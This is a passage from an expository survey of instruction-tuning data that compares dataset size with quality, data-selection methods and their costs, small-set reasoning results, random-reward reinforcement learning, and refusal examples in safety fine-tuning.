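| Ling 2.0 | 2025 | 2.0 million | Mix of general, reasoning and industrial tasks |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 2025 | 2.15 million | Mix of public and model-written sets |
| TypewriterLM (larger version) | 2026 | 287,860 | Texts printed before 1914 |

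Some developers count single exchanges as examples, and others count whole conversations. Even so, the general-purpose releases from late 2024 onwards use roughly 100 to 240 times as many examples as Guanaco. TypewriterLM, the historical model, is a special case, but its developers also built a set far larger than LIMA's.

### Why developers still use a million

These developers also care about quality. The Tülu 3 team filtered existing collections, removed examples that overlapped with test questions, and wrote new prompts to fill the remaining gaps, but still ended up with nearly a million pairs.

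One reason is that an assistant has to do many kinds of tasks. Djuhera and colleagues used a Llama model to label every example in the Tülu 3 mix and SmolTalk by task. About 36% of the Tülu 3 mix is maths, 25% is requests for information and 15% is coding. Editing, creative writing, brainstorming and advice make up only about 10%, but that is still more than 90,000 examples. In SmolTalk, those four make up around 30%, and 70% of the conversations have several turns, compared with 5% in the Tülu 3 mix.

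The same researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on each set with identical settings. Averaged over 14 tests, the base model scored 41.7, compared with 51.4 after training on SmolTalk and 50.3 after training on the Tülu 3 mix. A third set of similar size, built from Microsoft's Orca data, scored 47.7. The Tülu 3 mix did better than SmolTalk at writing short programs, with 58.5% against 54.5%. The contents of the sets therefore made a difference of several points, even with roughly the same number of examples. No set was best at everything, so a developer who wants every skill has good reason to combine them.

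Djuhera and colleagues combined the two best datasets into one called TuluTalk, using the labels to keep high-quality prompts and responses while preserving the range of tasks. TuluTalk is 14% smaller than the Tülu 3 mix and matches or beats both source datasets on key tests. Filtering for quality removed more than half of the combined pool of nearly two million examples, but it left about 800,000, far more than a thousand.

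Cost is another reason. People wrote Llama 2's examples, and each additional one cost Meta about as much as the last. Models wrote most of the responses in the newer sets, at a small fraction of the price. Training on them also adds little to the cost of the whole project. The Olmo 3 family's post-training data totals 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 5 trillion in the smallest pretraining run in Lambert's estimate. It makes sense to keep doubtful examples, because a redundant one costs almost nothing and a missing skill could embarrass the developer.

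### Picking the best of a weak set

Researchers began to automate the choice of examples soon after LIMA. AlpaGasus (2023) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to grade all 52,000 Alpaca examples from 1 to 5, then trained a better model than Alpaca on the roughly 9,000 that scored at least 4.5. Later that year, DEITA used one model to score the complexity of each instruction and another to score the quality of each response, and skipped any example too similar to one it had already chosen. DEITA reported that a model trained on 6,000 examples could match models trained on more than ten times as many.

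Later methods went further. Jiang, Li and colleagues, in *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning*, look for requests that the base model handles badly even with help. They find the most similar example elsewhere in the dataset, put it in the prompt, and measure how the model's loss on the correct response changes:

$$\text{weakness}(x, y) = L(y \mid x, \text{similar example}) - L(y \mid x)$$

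Here *x* is the instruction, *y* is the response and *L* is the average loss per token. A high value means that seeing a similar example made the model's prediction worse, which the researchers take as a sign that the model needs training on that kind of request.

The researchers kept the top 1% of Alpaca, or 520 examples. Llama 2 7B scored 39.5 on the AlpacaEval leaderboard after training on them, compared with 27.8 after training on all 52,002. Its average on four multiple-choice tests also rose, from 55.3 to 56.2. A smaller set also means fewer updates, and a model could improve simply by training for less time on mediocre data. But random subsets of the same size, which the researchers tried on the original LLaMA, always did worse than the full set, so the choice of examples must have caused the improvement.

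Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, retested DEITA and three other methods alongside their own. Each method selected a tenth of WizardLM's data or of Alpaca-GPT4, a version of Alpaca with better responses. A model judge preferred every method's model to the one trained on the full set, though DEITA's lead was the smallest in all four comparisons. Most benchmark scores were also higher after training on a subset. Maths with the WizardLM data was an exception, where Llama 3.1 8B solved 55.4% of the GSM8K problems after training on the full set and at most 52.8% after training on a subset. The main comparisons don't include a random subset, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from choosing good examples rather than from training on fewer.

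Alpaca is easy to improve by filtering because it is an early, cheaply made, noisy dataset with short responses. Training on a well-chosen tenth of it works better than training on all of it, but the same may not be true of a dataset that its developers had already cleaned.

### Random choice from large pools

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, tested this on pools closer to what developers use. Several of the researchers worked at Alibaba, whose Qwen2 models had used more than 500,000 fine-tuning examples. One pool was OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of about a million examples from 16 sources. The other was about 440,000 English conversations between real people and ChatGPT, taken from WildChat. The researchers used six published methods to choose 10,000 examples from each pool, and drew five random sets of 10,000 for comparison. They trained every model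 for three passes over its data. The scores given below are averages across reasoning, maths, coding, knowledge and instruction following.

| Pool | Base model | Random, five draws | Best of six methods | All examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 | Llama 3 8B | 51.6–54.0 | 53.5 | 57.2 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | Qwen2 7B | 57.0–59.3 | 59.6 | 59.7 |
| WildChat | Llama 3 8B | 52.8–54.4 | 54.6 | 54.6 |
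| WildChat | Qwen2 7B | 58.5–59.6 | 60.5 | 61.7 |

The best method beat the best random draw in three of the four rows, by less than a point each time. A different method won on each pool, so a developer couldn't have known in advance which to use, and both winners took days to run. The researchers' significance tests found no method better than random choice, but they are weak evidence because they pool scores from benchmarks on which models get anywhere from 30% to 85%, and that spread would hide a gain of one or two points. The overlap between the scores is more convincing evidence that the methods add little.

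Training on everything (last column) beat the average random draw by between one and four points, but required 44 to 100 times as much training. Most of the four-point gain came from maths. Llama 3 solved 55% of the GSM8K problems before fine-tuning, 57% on average after 10,000 random OpenHermes examples, and 73% after all of them. The full WildChat pool, mostly ordinary conversation, brought it only to 57%. So a very large set helped, but only when it contained a lot of the skill being tested. Qwen2, which started at 72%, did slightly better with 10,000 random OpenHermes examples than with the full million.

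Shu and colleagues found even less benefit from using most of a large dataset. They fine-tuned Ling-mini-2.0, a 16-billion-parameter model, on parts of the Ling 2.0 data and averaged five runs for each result. Training on all two million examples gave an average score of 83.3 on four tests of maths, knowledge, coding and reasoning. Training on a random 3.5% of them, or 70,000 examples, gave 82.6, so the other 1.93 million added only 0.7 points. The main results don't include the base model's scores, which makes this difference harder to interpret, because a base model that already scored 80 would have had little to gain from any dataset.

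The redundancy in the paper's title is in how selection methods describe examples. Many methods describe each example by a long list of numbers from inside a language model and then look for similar lists. Shu and colleagues kept only the sign of each number in the pool's lists and got almost the same maths score, 87.7% instead of 87.6%, which suggests that the lists hold far more detail than the search needs. They then compressed the lists in two ways, and the better method scored 84.0 with 3.5% of the data, slightly above the full set. But the method, as they describe it, searches for training examples that resemble the test questions, and they report the better of two settings, so this result is harder to trust than the less impressive one from random selection.

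### Choosing with the test in mind

The strongest evidence that selection can work at scale comes from Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*. They rebuilt the pool that the Tülu 2 team had chosen from, without the team's downsampling, and got 5.8 million examples. Four of the seven methods they tested at both sizes chose a worse set of 10,000 examples from this full pool than from a pool of 200,000. A likely reason is that a larger pool contains more outliers, and a method that picks the highest-scoring examples will select them.

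The method that did best, RDS+, starts from a few dozen to a few hundred sample questions for each target test. It runs these questions and every example in the pool through a language model and averages the model's internal activations for each one, giving later tokens more weight. It then cycles through the questions, each time picking the unused example whose average is closest to the current question's, until the set is full.

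| 326,000 examples from the Tülu 2 pool | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|
| Random | 44.5 |
| Random, with sources balanced | 47.5 |
| The Tülu 2 team's own mix | 49.5 |
| RDS+ | 50.9 |

Training on all 5.8 million examples also gave 50.9, so about 6% of the data matched the full set here. Selections of more than a million examples did slightly better than the full set. Every model was trained for two passes over its data, so using the full set took about 18 times as much training.

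RDS+ had an advantage, though, because its sample questions came from the same sources as the tests. Ivison and colleagues checked how much this mattered by instead using questions from Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. On the Tülu 2 pool, the average score fell only slightly, to 50.4. On the Tülu 3 pool, where they chose 939,000 examples for Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 76.1 to 67.3, well below the 74.7 for a balanced random draw. The model trained on this selection scored highest of all on AlpacaEval but did very badly on reading comprehension and multilingual questions. A developer who knows exactly what an assistant will have to do can pick data for it efficiently, but nobody knows that for a general assistant, and selecting data for the wrong tasks can give much worse results than selecting at random.

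The official Tülu 3 mix, which the team assembled carefully, scored 73.3, slightly below random sets of the same size from the unfiltered pool. This suggests that once a pool consists of decent sources, the exact choice of examples has only a modest effect on the average score. The team was also aiming at goals such as safety that these seven tests don't measure.

### What the choosing costs

A selection method has to look at every example in the pool, including all those it rejects. Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, therefore write the full cost of training on *k* chosen examples from a pool *D* as

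$$C(k) = c\,k + \sum_{x \in D} C_v(x)$$

where *c* is the cost of training on one example and *C<sub>v</sub>*(*x*) is the cost of scoring example *x*. Counting shared words costs almost nothing. Measuring perplexity takes one run of the model per example. Methods that work out how an example would change the model's parameters cost about three times that, which is as much as training on the example once. If the same model does the scoring and the training, such a method uses up a full pass over the pool before training begins.

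Yin and Rush trained more than 600 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on subsets of varying size from a pool of examples, chosen by five methods, one of them random. For a fixed amount of computation, the sophisticated methods were almost never the best choice, and simpler ones such as word matching usually did best. They estimate that selecting by perplexity is worth the extra computation only if the model being trained is about five times as large as the scoring model, and that the parameter-based methods need a ratio of about ten. A developer who scores a pool once and then trains many models on it can spread the scoring computation across them.

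The same accounting explains why Ivison and colleagues saw a benefit only for large selections. They estimate that training takes three times as much computation per token as scoring. With two passes of training, scoring 5.8 million examples of average length takes as much computation as training on about 970,000. Choosing 10,000 examples this way therefore takes nearly a hundred times as much computation as training on them, and a developer could have trained on almost a million random ones instead. Choosing 326,000 examples and training on them takes as much computation as training on about 1.3 million. At around 326,000 selected examples, RDS+ began to beat random choice for the same total computation, and it still needed less than a quarter of the computation for training on the full pool.

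Which data is best may also depend on how much training the model will get. *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (Wan, Zhang and Jin, 2025) illustrates this with a small network learning a wavy curve. With little training, the network did better when trained on points that followed only the underlying straight line, but with more training it did better on points that also showed the waves. This is a reason to be wary of any ranking of datasets based on a single amount of training, although such a simple experiment can't show that language models behave the same way.

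### Four meanings of quality

When people say that quality beats quantity, they can mean correct responses, difficult prompts, a diverse set, or long, detailed responses. These properties tend to occur together, and automatic scores don't separate them. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training*, report that several popular measures, including difficulty and reward-model scores, reflect the same few properties of the updates an example causes in the network. If so, researchers who use different scores may be selecting for much the same thing.

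**Correctness** has the least evidence. None of the selection studies here added errors to some of a set of correct answers while keeping topic, layout and length the same. The closest they come is filtering by an overall grade. *Magpie* (2024) gets a chat model to write both sides of a conversation by giving it only the marker that opens a user's turn, then compares 300,000 raw examples with 300,000 filtered ones. For the larger of two generating models, filtering raised the ordinary win rate on AlpacaEval from 22.2% to 29.5%. The length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers, rose only from 21.7% to 25.1%, so the filtered set evidently taught longer answers too. For the smaller generating model, the length-controlled rate rose by less than a point.

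Diversity has clearer support. When Ivison and colleagues randomly drew 326,000 examples, taking equal numbers from each source raised the average score by three points compared with sampling from the whole pool. The pool was mostly FLAN and a related dataset, so balancing the sources added more conversation and code. Both draws were random, so the gain can't have come from scoring individual examples, but differences in style and length between the sources may have contributed.

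Xia and colleagues tested diversity in another way, by sorting OpenHermes into clusters by topic and taking the highest-scoring examples from each cluster rather than the highest-scoring overall. This improved six of eight results, in one case by almost five points, and they conclude that diversity matters more than quality. Scoring had made the sets too narrow, and clustering mostly corrected this, but even with clustering, none of the four methods beat the average random draw.

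Length is the easiest property to select for, and the results conflict. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 longest responses in Alpaca. GPT-4 preferred this model to one trained on the LIMA set in 46.3% of comparisons and preferred the LIMA model in 28.3%. The longest-response model also beat one trained on the 1,000 examples that AlpaGasus's grader rated highest. That grader had given most of the longest responses only 3.5 out of 5, too low to be selected. In a separate test, human raters told to ignore length preferred the longest-response model to one trained on all of Alpaca 71% of the time.

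Length alone can't explain the win over LIMA, because LIMA's responses are more than twice as long as the longest in Alpaca and the two models gave answers of similar length. Zhao and colleagues then kept the 1,000 prompts but had GPT-3.5 Turbo criticise the responses and rewrite them with more detail and better structure. Across three base models, training on the rewritten responses beat LIMA in an average of 59.9% of comparisons and lost in 20.2%. Because the prompts stayed the same, this is a fairly clean test of presentation, at least as rated by a model judge.

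On larger pools, Xia and colleagues found that taking long examples from each cluster raised Llama 3's average to 56.2 on OpenHermes, higher than any random draw, but gave Qwen2 no advantage. When Shu and colleagues used the longest 3.5% of the Ling 2.0 data, the average fell to 74.2, more than eight points below random selection, and the score on BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles, fell from 78 to 58. A long response in a set full of terse replies probably explains something, but in a modern set, where detailed responses are normal, the longest may be rambling conversations or answers that don't fit within the training limit.

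**Difficulty** also depends on how one measures it. A common score, instruction-following difficulty, divides the perplexity of a response with its instruction by the perplexity of the response alone. A ratio near 1 means the instruction hardly helped the model predict the response. Xia and colleagues found that choosing examples with high ratios from OpenHermes mostly picked very short instructions, averaging 42 tokens. When Ivison and colleagues chose 326,000 examples this way, the model did better on AlpacaEval than with any other automatic method they compared that wasn't guided by chat requests, but it scored 17 on SQuAD, a reading test, compared with 88 for balanced random choice. Han and Huang say in their abstract that more difficult examples tend to be less useful, but their analysis shows a weak positive correlation between difficulty and usefulness, of 0.39 on one dataset and 0.26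 on the other.

In *PiKa*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt to vary difficulty. They gave GPT-4o descriptions of imaginary specialists, such as engineers and doctors, and asked it to write requests each might make. GPT-4o also wrote several responses to every request, and a reward model picked the best. GPT-4o then rated the examples' difficulty, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 10,000 examples at each level.

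| 10,000 examples | Difficulty, 1–10 | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without specialists | 3.11 | 13.8% |
| Specialists, low | 2.91 | 21.9% |
| Specialists, middle | 3.64 | 24.4% |
| Specialists, expert | 7.39 | 31.0% |

Scores rise with difficulty among the sets with specialists. But the set without specialists scored eight points lower than the easiest of these, even though it was slightly harder. Something other than difficulty therefore accounts for that gap, which is almost as large as the nine points between the lowest and highest difficulty levels. Expert questions probably also got longer answers. PiKa's responses average about 1,300 tokens, much longer than those in comparable sets.

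These experiments kept the number of examples equal, but the amount of training depends on tokens.

| Comparison | Aimed to vary | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ivison and colleagues, balanced sources | Diversity | Style and length |
| Xia and colleagues, clusters | Diversity | Average score of the examples |
| Zhao and colleagues, longest responses | Length | Topics and graded quality |
| Zhao and colleagues, rewritten responses | Presentation | Amount of detail |
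| *Magpie*, filtering | Graded quality | Apparently length |
| Yin and colleagues, difficulty levels | Difficulty | Probably length |

A longer response takes more computation and gives the model more to imitate. None of these comparisons matched the number of training tokens, so some of the improvement attributed to better examples may come from having more text per example.

### Thirty thousand against a million

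Yin and colleagues compared the full PiKa set of 30,000 examples with much larger sets. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B. Arena-Hard also uses a model judge, while the last two columns come from tests with known answers.

| Training set | Examples | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | GSM8K maths | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PiKa | 30,000 | 32.8% | 33.5% | 52.8% | 63.5% |
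| Magpie-Pro, filtered | 300,000 | 24.1% | 23.9% | 47.9% | 63.2% |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 1 million | 12.4% | 7.7% | 67.0% | 67.1% |
| Meta's own training | over 10 million | 28.4% | 24.5% | 71.7% | 67.4% |

Training on PiKa beat training on a set ten times its size on all four measures, and training on a third of PiKa did nearly as well on AlpacaEval. The PiKa-trained model also beat Meta's own assistant in the judge's comparisons, although Meta also trained on preference data. GPT-4o both wrote PiKa's responses and judged most of the comparisons, which could have favoured PiKa, but GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 mini ranked the three models they compared in the same order on length-controlled win rate. PiKa is somewhat more repetitive than Magpie-Pro by the paper's measure of diversity, so variety doesn't explain its lead.

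PiKa is small compared with other recent sets, but its responses total about 39 million tokens, some 50 times the length of LIMA's whole training set. Llama 3 8B was also pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, ten times as many as LIMA's base model.

The model trained on OpenHermes's million examples was the weakest chatbot in the table, but it scored 14 percentage points higher than the PiKa model on maths. As in the imitation studies, judges and checkable tests ranked the same models in opposite orders. Yin and colleagues attribute the maths gap to PiKa's shortage of maths examples and plan to add maths and code in later versions. That would probably work, but it would also make the set larger. The Tülu mixes grew in the same way, as their developers added data for one skill after another.

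## Whether small sets work only on some base models

PiKa's 30,000 examples produced a good chatbot that was weak at maths, which suggests that hard reasoning needs far more data than conversation does. Since 2025, several teams have reported the opposite. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) and *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) got strong results in competition maths from a thousand worked solutions or fewer. *LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used 78 demonstrations of an AI agent at work. *SWE-Prime* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trained on a tenth of a large collection of successful coding runs and got better results than training on all of them.

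| Model | Starting model | Examples | Test | Before | After | Same start, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMO | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 817 | AIME 2024 | 16.5% | 57.1% | 50.2% (114,000 examples) |
| s1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 | AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 50.0% | 53.3% (59,000) |
| LIMI | GLM-4.5, 355B | 78 | AgencyBench | 45.1% | 73.5% | 47.8% (10,000) |
| SWE-Prime | GLM-4.7-Flash, 30B | about 3,200 | SWE-bench Verified | 40.4% | 51.4% | 41.4% (32,161) |

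LIMO and s1 started from the same model, but the starting scores they report on AIME 2024 are ten points apart. The test has only 30 problems, so the gap amounts to three problems, and the teams generated answers differently.

All four projects started from Qwen and GLM models that their developers had already trained as assistants, rather than from base models, so the small sets added to ordinary post-training and did not replace it. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) notes that most attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's reasoning model by fine-tuning also began with instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, and cites evidence that the instruction-tuned versions learn more efficiently than the base versions.

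### Solutions that need not be right

Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of maths problems. They dropped any that a 7-billion-parameter maths model could solve in a few attempts, then any solved too often by much stronger reasoning models. For the 817 that remained, they collected solutions from people and models such as DeepSeek-R1, and picked the solutions that spelled out the hard steps and included frequent checks of the results.

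Much of this care may have been unnecessary. In a side experiment, the team trained the same Qwen model on 500 easy problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and it scored about 35% on AIME, roughly double its starting score. When trained on 500 past AIME problems instead, it scored 51.5%. The model probably learned from the solutions to reason at length and check its work, since easy problems can hardly have taught it competition maths.

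The s1 set supports the same conclusion. Muennighoff and colleagues had Google's Gemini solve 59,029 questions, removed those that either of two Qwen models could already answer, and sampled 1,000 of the rest from 50 subjects, favouring long solutions. Only 53.6% of the chosen solutions were correct according to their own grader. They kept the wrong ones because they wanted to capture the reasoning process. Guha and colleagues found that filtering out doubtful answers did not significantly improve results.

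s1 also raised the AIME score to 56.7% without further training. Each time the model produced the marker that ends its reasoning, s1 replaced the marker with "Wait", which often led the model to find a mistake.

Training on 1,000 examples took 7 GPU-hours, compared with 394 for the full pool of 59,000. The claim that the other 58,000 examples add little is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the effect of using the full pool on AIME scores runs from a 13-point loss to a 20-point gain.

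### Seventy-eight demonstrations and a tenth of the runs

LIMI has the fewest examples and the weakest evidence. Four doctoral students worked through 78 software and research requests with GPT-5, repeating each until it succeeded. The recordings of these sessions average 42,400 tokens, so the set totals about 3.3 million tokens, more than four times as many as LIMA's.

AgencyBench has only ten tasks. One is to build a web version of the board game Gomoku, from the basic rules up to an advanced computer opponent. Xiao and colleagues illustrate their user queries with a Gomoku project that has the same stages. If that query was in the training set, the test was not independent of the training data.

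The gain also barely carried over to other tests. On seven scores from other benchmarks, LIMI averaged 45.6 and the original GLM-4.5 averaged 42.1 when both used the command-line tool from the demonstrations. (The paper's average for LIMI, 57.2, is higher because it includes AgencyBench.) Without the tool, the averages were 50.0 and 48.7. Most of what LIMI learned therefore seems specific to one kind of task in one software environment. The 10,000 examples in the comparison came from a different project, so that result can't isolate the effect of the number of examples either.

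The SWE-Prime comparison is much better controlled. Zheng and colleagues began with 32,161 runs in which a large Qwen model had fixed a software bug. They scored each run on the model's working habits, such as reading the code before editing and testing afterwards, and whether the final change was compact. They kept the best tenth, spread across different kinds of bug. A language model then rated each stretch of these runs, and only the good stretches counted towards the loss. These are the shares of SWE-bench Verified problems solved.

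| Starting model | Before | All runs | Random tenth | Best tenth, whole runs | Best tenth, good stretches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 25.2% | 36.8% | 26.6% | 34.6% | 39.6% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 40.4% | 41.4% | 39.6% | 43.6% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 44.8% | 51.0% | 41.2% | 50.2% | 53.2% |

Training on well-chosen runs worked far better than training on randomly chosen ones, which made two of the models worse than before. But training on whole runs from the best tenth beat training on the full set for only one of the three models. SWE-Prime's consistent lead depended on ignoring the poor stretches within runs. The paper doesn't report a model trained on all 32,161 runs with their poor stretches ignored, which might have done better still.

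The team chose the 10% figure by testing Qwen3-Coder on SWE-bench Verified. This favours that model's result on that benchmark, but the lead also held for the other models and on a second, harder benchmark.

### The same examples on other models

Ye and colleagues tested whether the starting model mattered by training the older Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same 817 examples they had used to train LIMO from Qwen2.5-32B. The two starting models have the same architecture and number of parameters, but the developers had pretrained the older one on less maths and code, and the data was of lower quality. After training on the 817 examples, the older model scored 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH-500, while LIMO scored 57.1% and 94.8%.

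This comparison is the best evidence that LIMO's success depended on its starting model. It doesn't prove that pretraining made the difference, because the two models had also gone through different post-training, and it compares final scores rather than gains.

Llama gained little from the LIMO data. In *Input-Time Scaling* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B scored between 2.5% and 9.2% on AIME 2024 after training on it, depending on what irrelevant text the researchers added to the prompts. A comparison set that they label low quality did just as well on AIME, though worse on easier competition problems. This Llama is a quarter of the size of LIMO's Qwen, so its low scores may be due to size rather than to something Qwen has and Llama lacks.

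Model size alone can make a large difference. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct reached 63.3% on AIME 2024 after training on 17,000 worked solutions released by the company Bespoke Labs, according to the s1 paper. Guha and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter version scored 14.3% on the same test after training on the Bespoke set, slightly below the 15.0% they give for the model before that training.

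### Rewards handed out at random

Reinforcement learning can also show how much the starting model contributes. Shao and colleagues assigned rewards at random instead of checking whether each answer was right.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse.

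One explanation, argued in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), is that Qwen had seen the test problems during training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama 3.1 8B did so for 3.8%. The random-reward gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards shift Qwen from reasoning towards retrieving stored answers. If Qwen is recalling answers, some of the gain from small fine-tuning sets on old benchmarks could also be recall.

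Shao and colleagues instead suspected the training algorithm, which limits how far one update can change the model. They think this limit favours behaviours the model already has, such as Qwen's tendency to reason in code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both explanations. It reports gains on other model families, and its training problems came from datasets not listed among Qwen2.5-Math's sources. But the developer's list doesn't rule out copies of the same problems elsewhere in a trillion tokens of text.

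In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoided this uncertainty by using OLMo 2 7B, which has public checkpoints from throughout its training, and newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, even correct rewards raised accuracy by less than a point. By the end of pretraining, correct rewards added 79.5 points on average and random rewards 4.3. After only 5 billion tokens of midtraining, random rewards added 26.8 points.

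That last average depended a lot on luck, with four of the eight runs reaching 59% or more and producing most of the gain. Across twelve midtraining checkpoints, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10 points.

Still, the difference between the two stages seems real. The team trained the last pretraining checkpoint and the first midtraining checkpoint on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the midtraining checkpoint had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the pretraining checkpoint gained 2.9. Since the training signal was the same, the difference must have come from the models.

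In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. One later checkpoint's score rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, its score never exceeded 23%. A model can't learn arithmetic from random tokens, so it must have become more reliable at something it could already do. They acknowledge that it may only have found a better way of generating answers.

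These results mean that small-set studies need stronger evidence. If a model can gain 20 points from training that contains no information about the right answers, a similar gain from a thousand good examples is weak evidence that their quality caused it.

### What the models had already read

Muennighoff and colleagues offer the most likely explanation for their result. They suggest that the model's trillions of tokens of pretraining text contained large amounts of reasoning, and that their examples only activated an ability the model already had. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) restates this explanation, describing reasoning as "latent in pretrained weights".

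What is known about Qwen's training fits this explanation. According to *A Comparative Study of Specialized LLMs as Dense Retrievers* (2025), Qwen2.5's pretraining included data from the specialised Qwen2.5-Math, whose maths corpus has more than a trillion tokens. But the amount of maths can't be the whole explanation, because Llama models responded poorly to random rewards even though Ye and colleagues put Llama 3's mathematical text at 3.7 trillion tokens. The kind of text probably matters more, especially worked solutions in the style that later training calls for. In OLMo 2, the random-reward gains first appeared at midtraining, which uses curated, task-focused data. In their "Okay" experiment, Wang and colleagues traced much of Olmo 3's reasoning to synthetic solutions in its midtraining data.

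Base models may also have been trained on a lot of chat-style data. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes turning ordinary pretraining documents into instruction-answer pairs, about three per document. The larger of its two datasets has around 300 billion tokens, 400,000 times as many as LIMA's.

*Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) tested whether a model pretrained without reasoning data can catch up through more intensive fine-tuning. It concludes that including reasoning data in pretraining gives a "durable, compounding advantage", and that some of the benefit of pretraining data appears only after fine-tuning. A base model's scores can therefore be a poor guide to how much further training will improve it. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo checkpoints that both scored 3.5% on arithmetic. After identical training with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%.

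### Where hundreds of thousands of examples still help

Even on the Qwen model used for LIMO and s1, training on a thousand examples didn't give the best results. DeepSeek trained the base version of Qwen2.5-32B on 800,000 examples and got 72.6% on AIME 2024, about 15 points above LIMO. Muennighoff and colleagues say it is still unknown whether 1,000 examples can match that.

*Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) compared selecting training examples carefully with adding more of them. A model trained on about 1,000 solutions to problems chosen to resemble the hard test questions scored 33.6% on those questions, compared with 28.4% for a model trained on 1,000 random solutions. Doubling the random set added 7 points, more than the 5.2 points from careful selection, even though the people selecting the problems had seen the test.

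Smaller models seem to need many more examples. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 53% on AIME 2025 after training on the OpenThoughts project's 1.2 million solutions, up from 25.3% with an earlier set of 114,000. The project's data also outperformed the LIMO set and an updated version of the s1 set on the same model.

The 1.2 million examples were still curated. The project used 16 answers to each question, so the set contains only about 75,000 questions, and drawing the questions from one or two good sources worked better than mixing sixteen. *InfiAlign* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2025) selected 92,000 examples from more than 10 million and matched DeepSeek's own 7-billion-parameter distilled model with about 12% as much data. That set is still more than a hundred times the size of LIMO's.

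Agents show the same pattern. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on increasing numbers of recorded runs and tested it on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified. The model solved 24.3% after 10,000 examples, 26.3% after 31,600 and 39.7% after 100,000. Most of the improvement came after 31,600 examples, so a developer who had stopped there because the curve looked flat would have missed it. More varied task descriptions may explain part of the last jump.

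### One model, one task

The number of examples needed therefore depends on both the model and the task. The Bespoke set shows how much the model matters, and the task matters just as much. At one point in pretraining, OLMo 2 reached 97.5% on looking up invented facts after training with correct rewards, but only 8.5% on arithmetic after the same kind of training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' definition of task complexity already takes both the model and the task into account.

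LIMO and s1 are therefore poor evidence that a small set can replace large-scale data. They could use so few examples because Alibaba had already trained their base models on a large amount of maths text. A team whose base model was not trained on such text would have to add it, either during fine-tuning or before.

A fair test needs a fully open base model, which rules out Qwen, Llama and GLM. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) offers a template for such a test. It pretrained an OLMo-2 model with about 1.5 billion parameters, saved copies at intervals, and put each copy through the same fine-tuning on maths solutions and the same reinforcement learning, so that only the amount of pretraining differed.

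The same design could test LIMO's claim on a model of the right size. Olmo 3 32B is fully open, and checkpoints exist from before its midtraining. A team could fine-tune copies from before and after midtraining on LIMO's 817 examples, and on sets of 10,000 and 100,000 other examples, with equal numbers of updates and several runs of each. A third copy would go through a shortened midtraining in which ordinary text replaces the worked solutions and chat-style data. The test problems would have to be newly written.

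If the gains depend mostly on what the base model has already learned, the 817 examples should help far more after midtraining than before it, and the copy never trained on worked solutions should need a much larger set to match the others. If the gains depend mostly on the quality of the examples, all three copies should improve by about the same amount.

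## Whether safe behaviour can be taught with few examples

A small set of examples might bring out safe behaviour, as LIMO and s1 brought out skill in maths, but teaching a model to follow instructions also teaches it to follow harmful ones. Only 13 of LIMA's thousand examples were refusals. Chen and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B complied with 66% of harmful requests as a base model and 84% after fine-tuning on the LIMA set. When the base model was given the URIAL prompt, which includes one sample refusal, it complied with 7%. The base model could evidently refuse harmful requests, but LIMA's examples mostly taught it to comply.

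### A few hundred refusals

Adding more refusals fixes much of this. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) took 2,000 questions that hired testers had used to provoke an earlier model, rewrote them as instructions, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write safe responses, mostly refusals. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 20,000 general examples from Alpaca plus 100 to 2,000 of these safety examples.

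Without any safety examples, 44 of the model's first 50 responses to malicious instructions were unsafe. Harmfulness scores began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000, between 2% and 5% of the training set, were enough to reduce them substantially. The model was no less useful on ordinary requests. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model was 30% without safety examples, 34% with 500 and 33% with 2,000.

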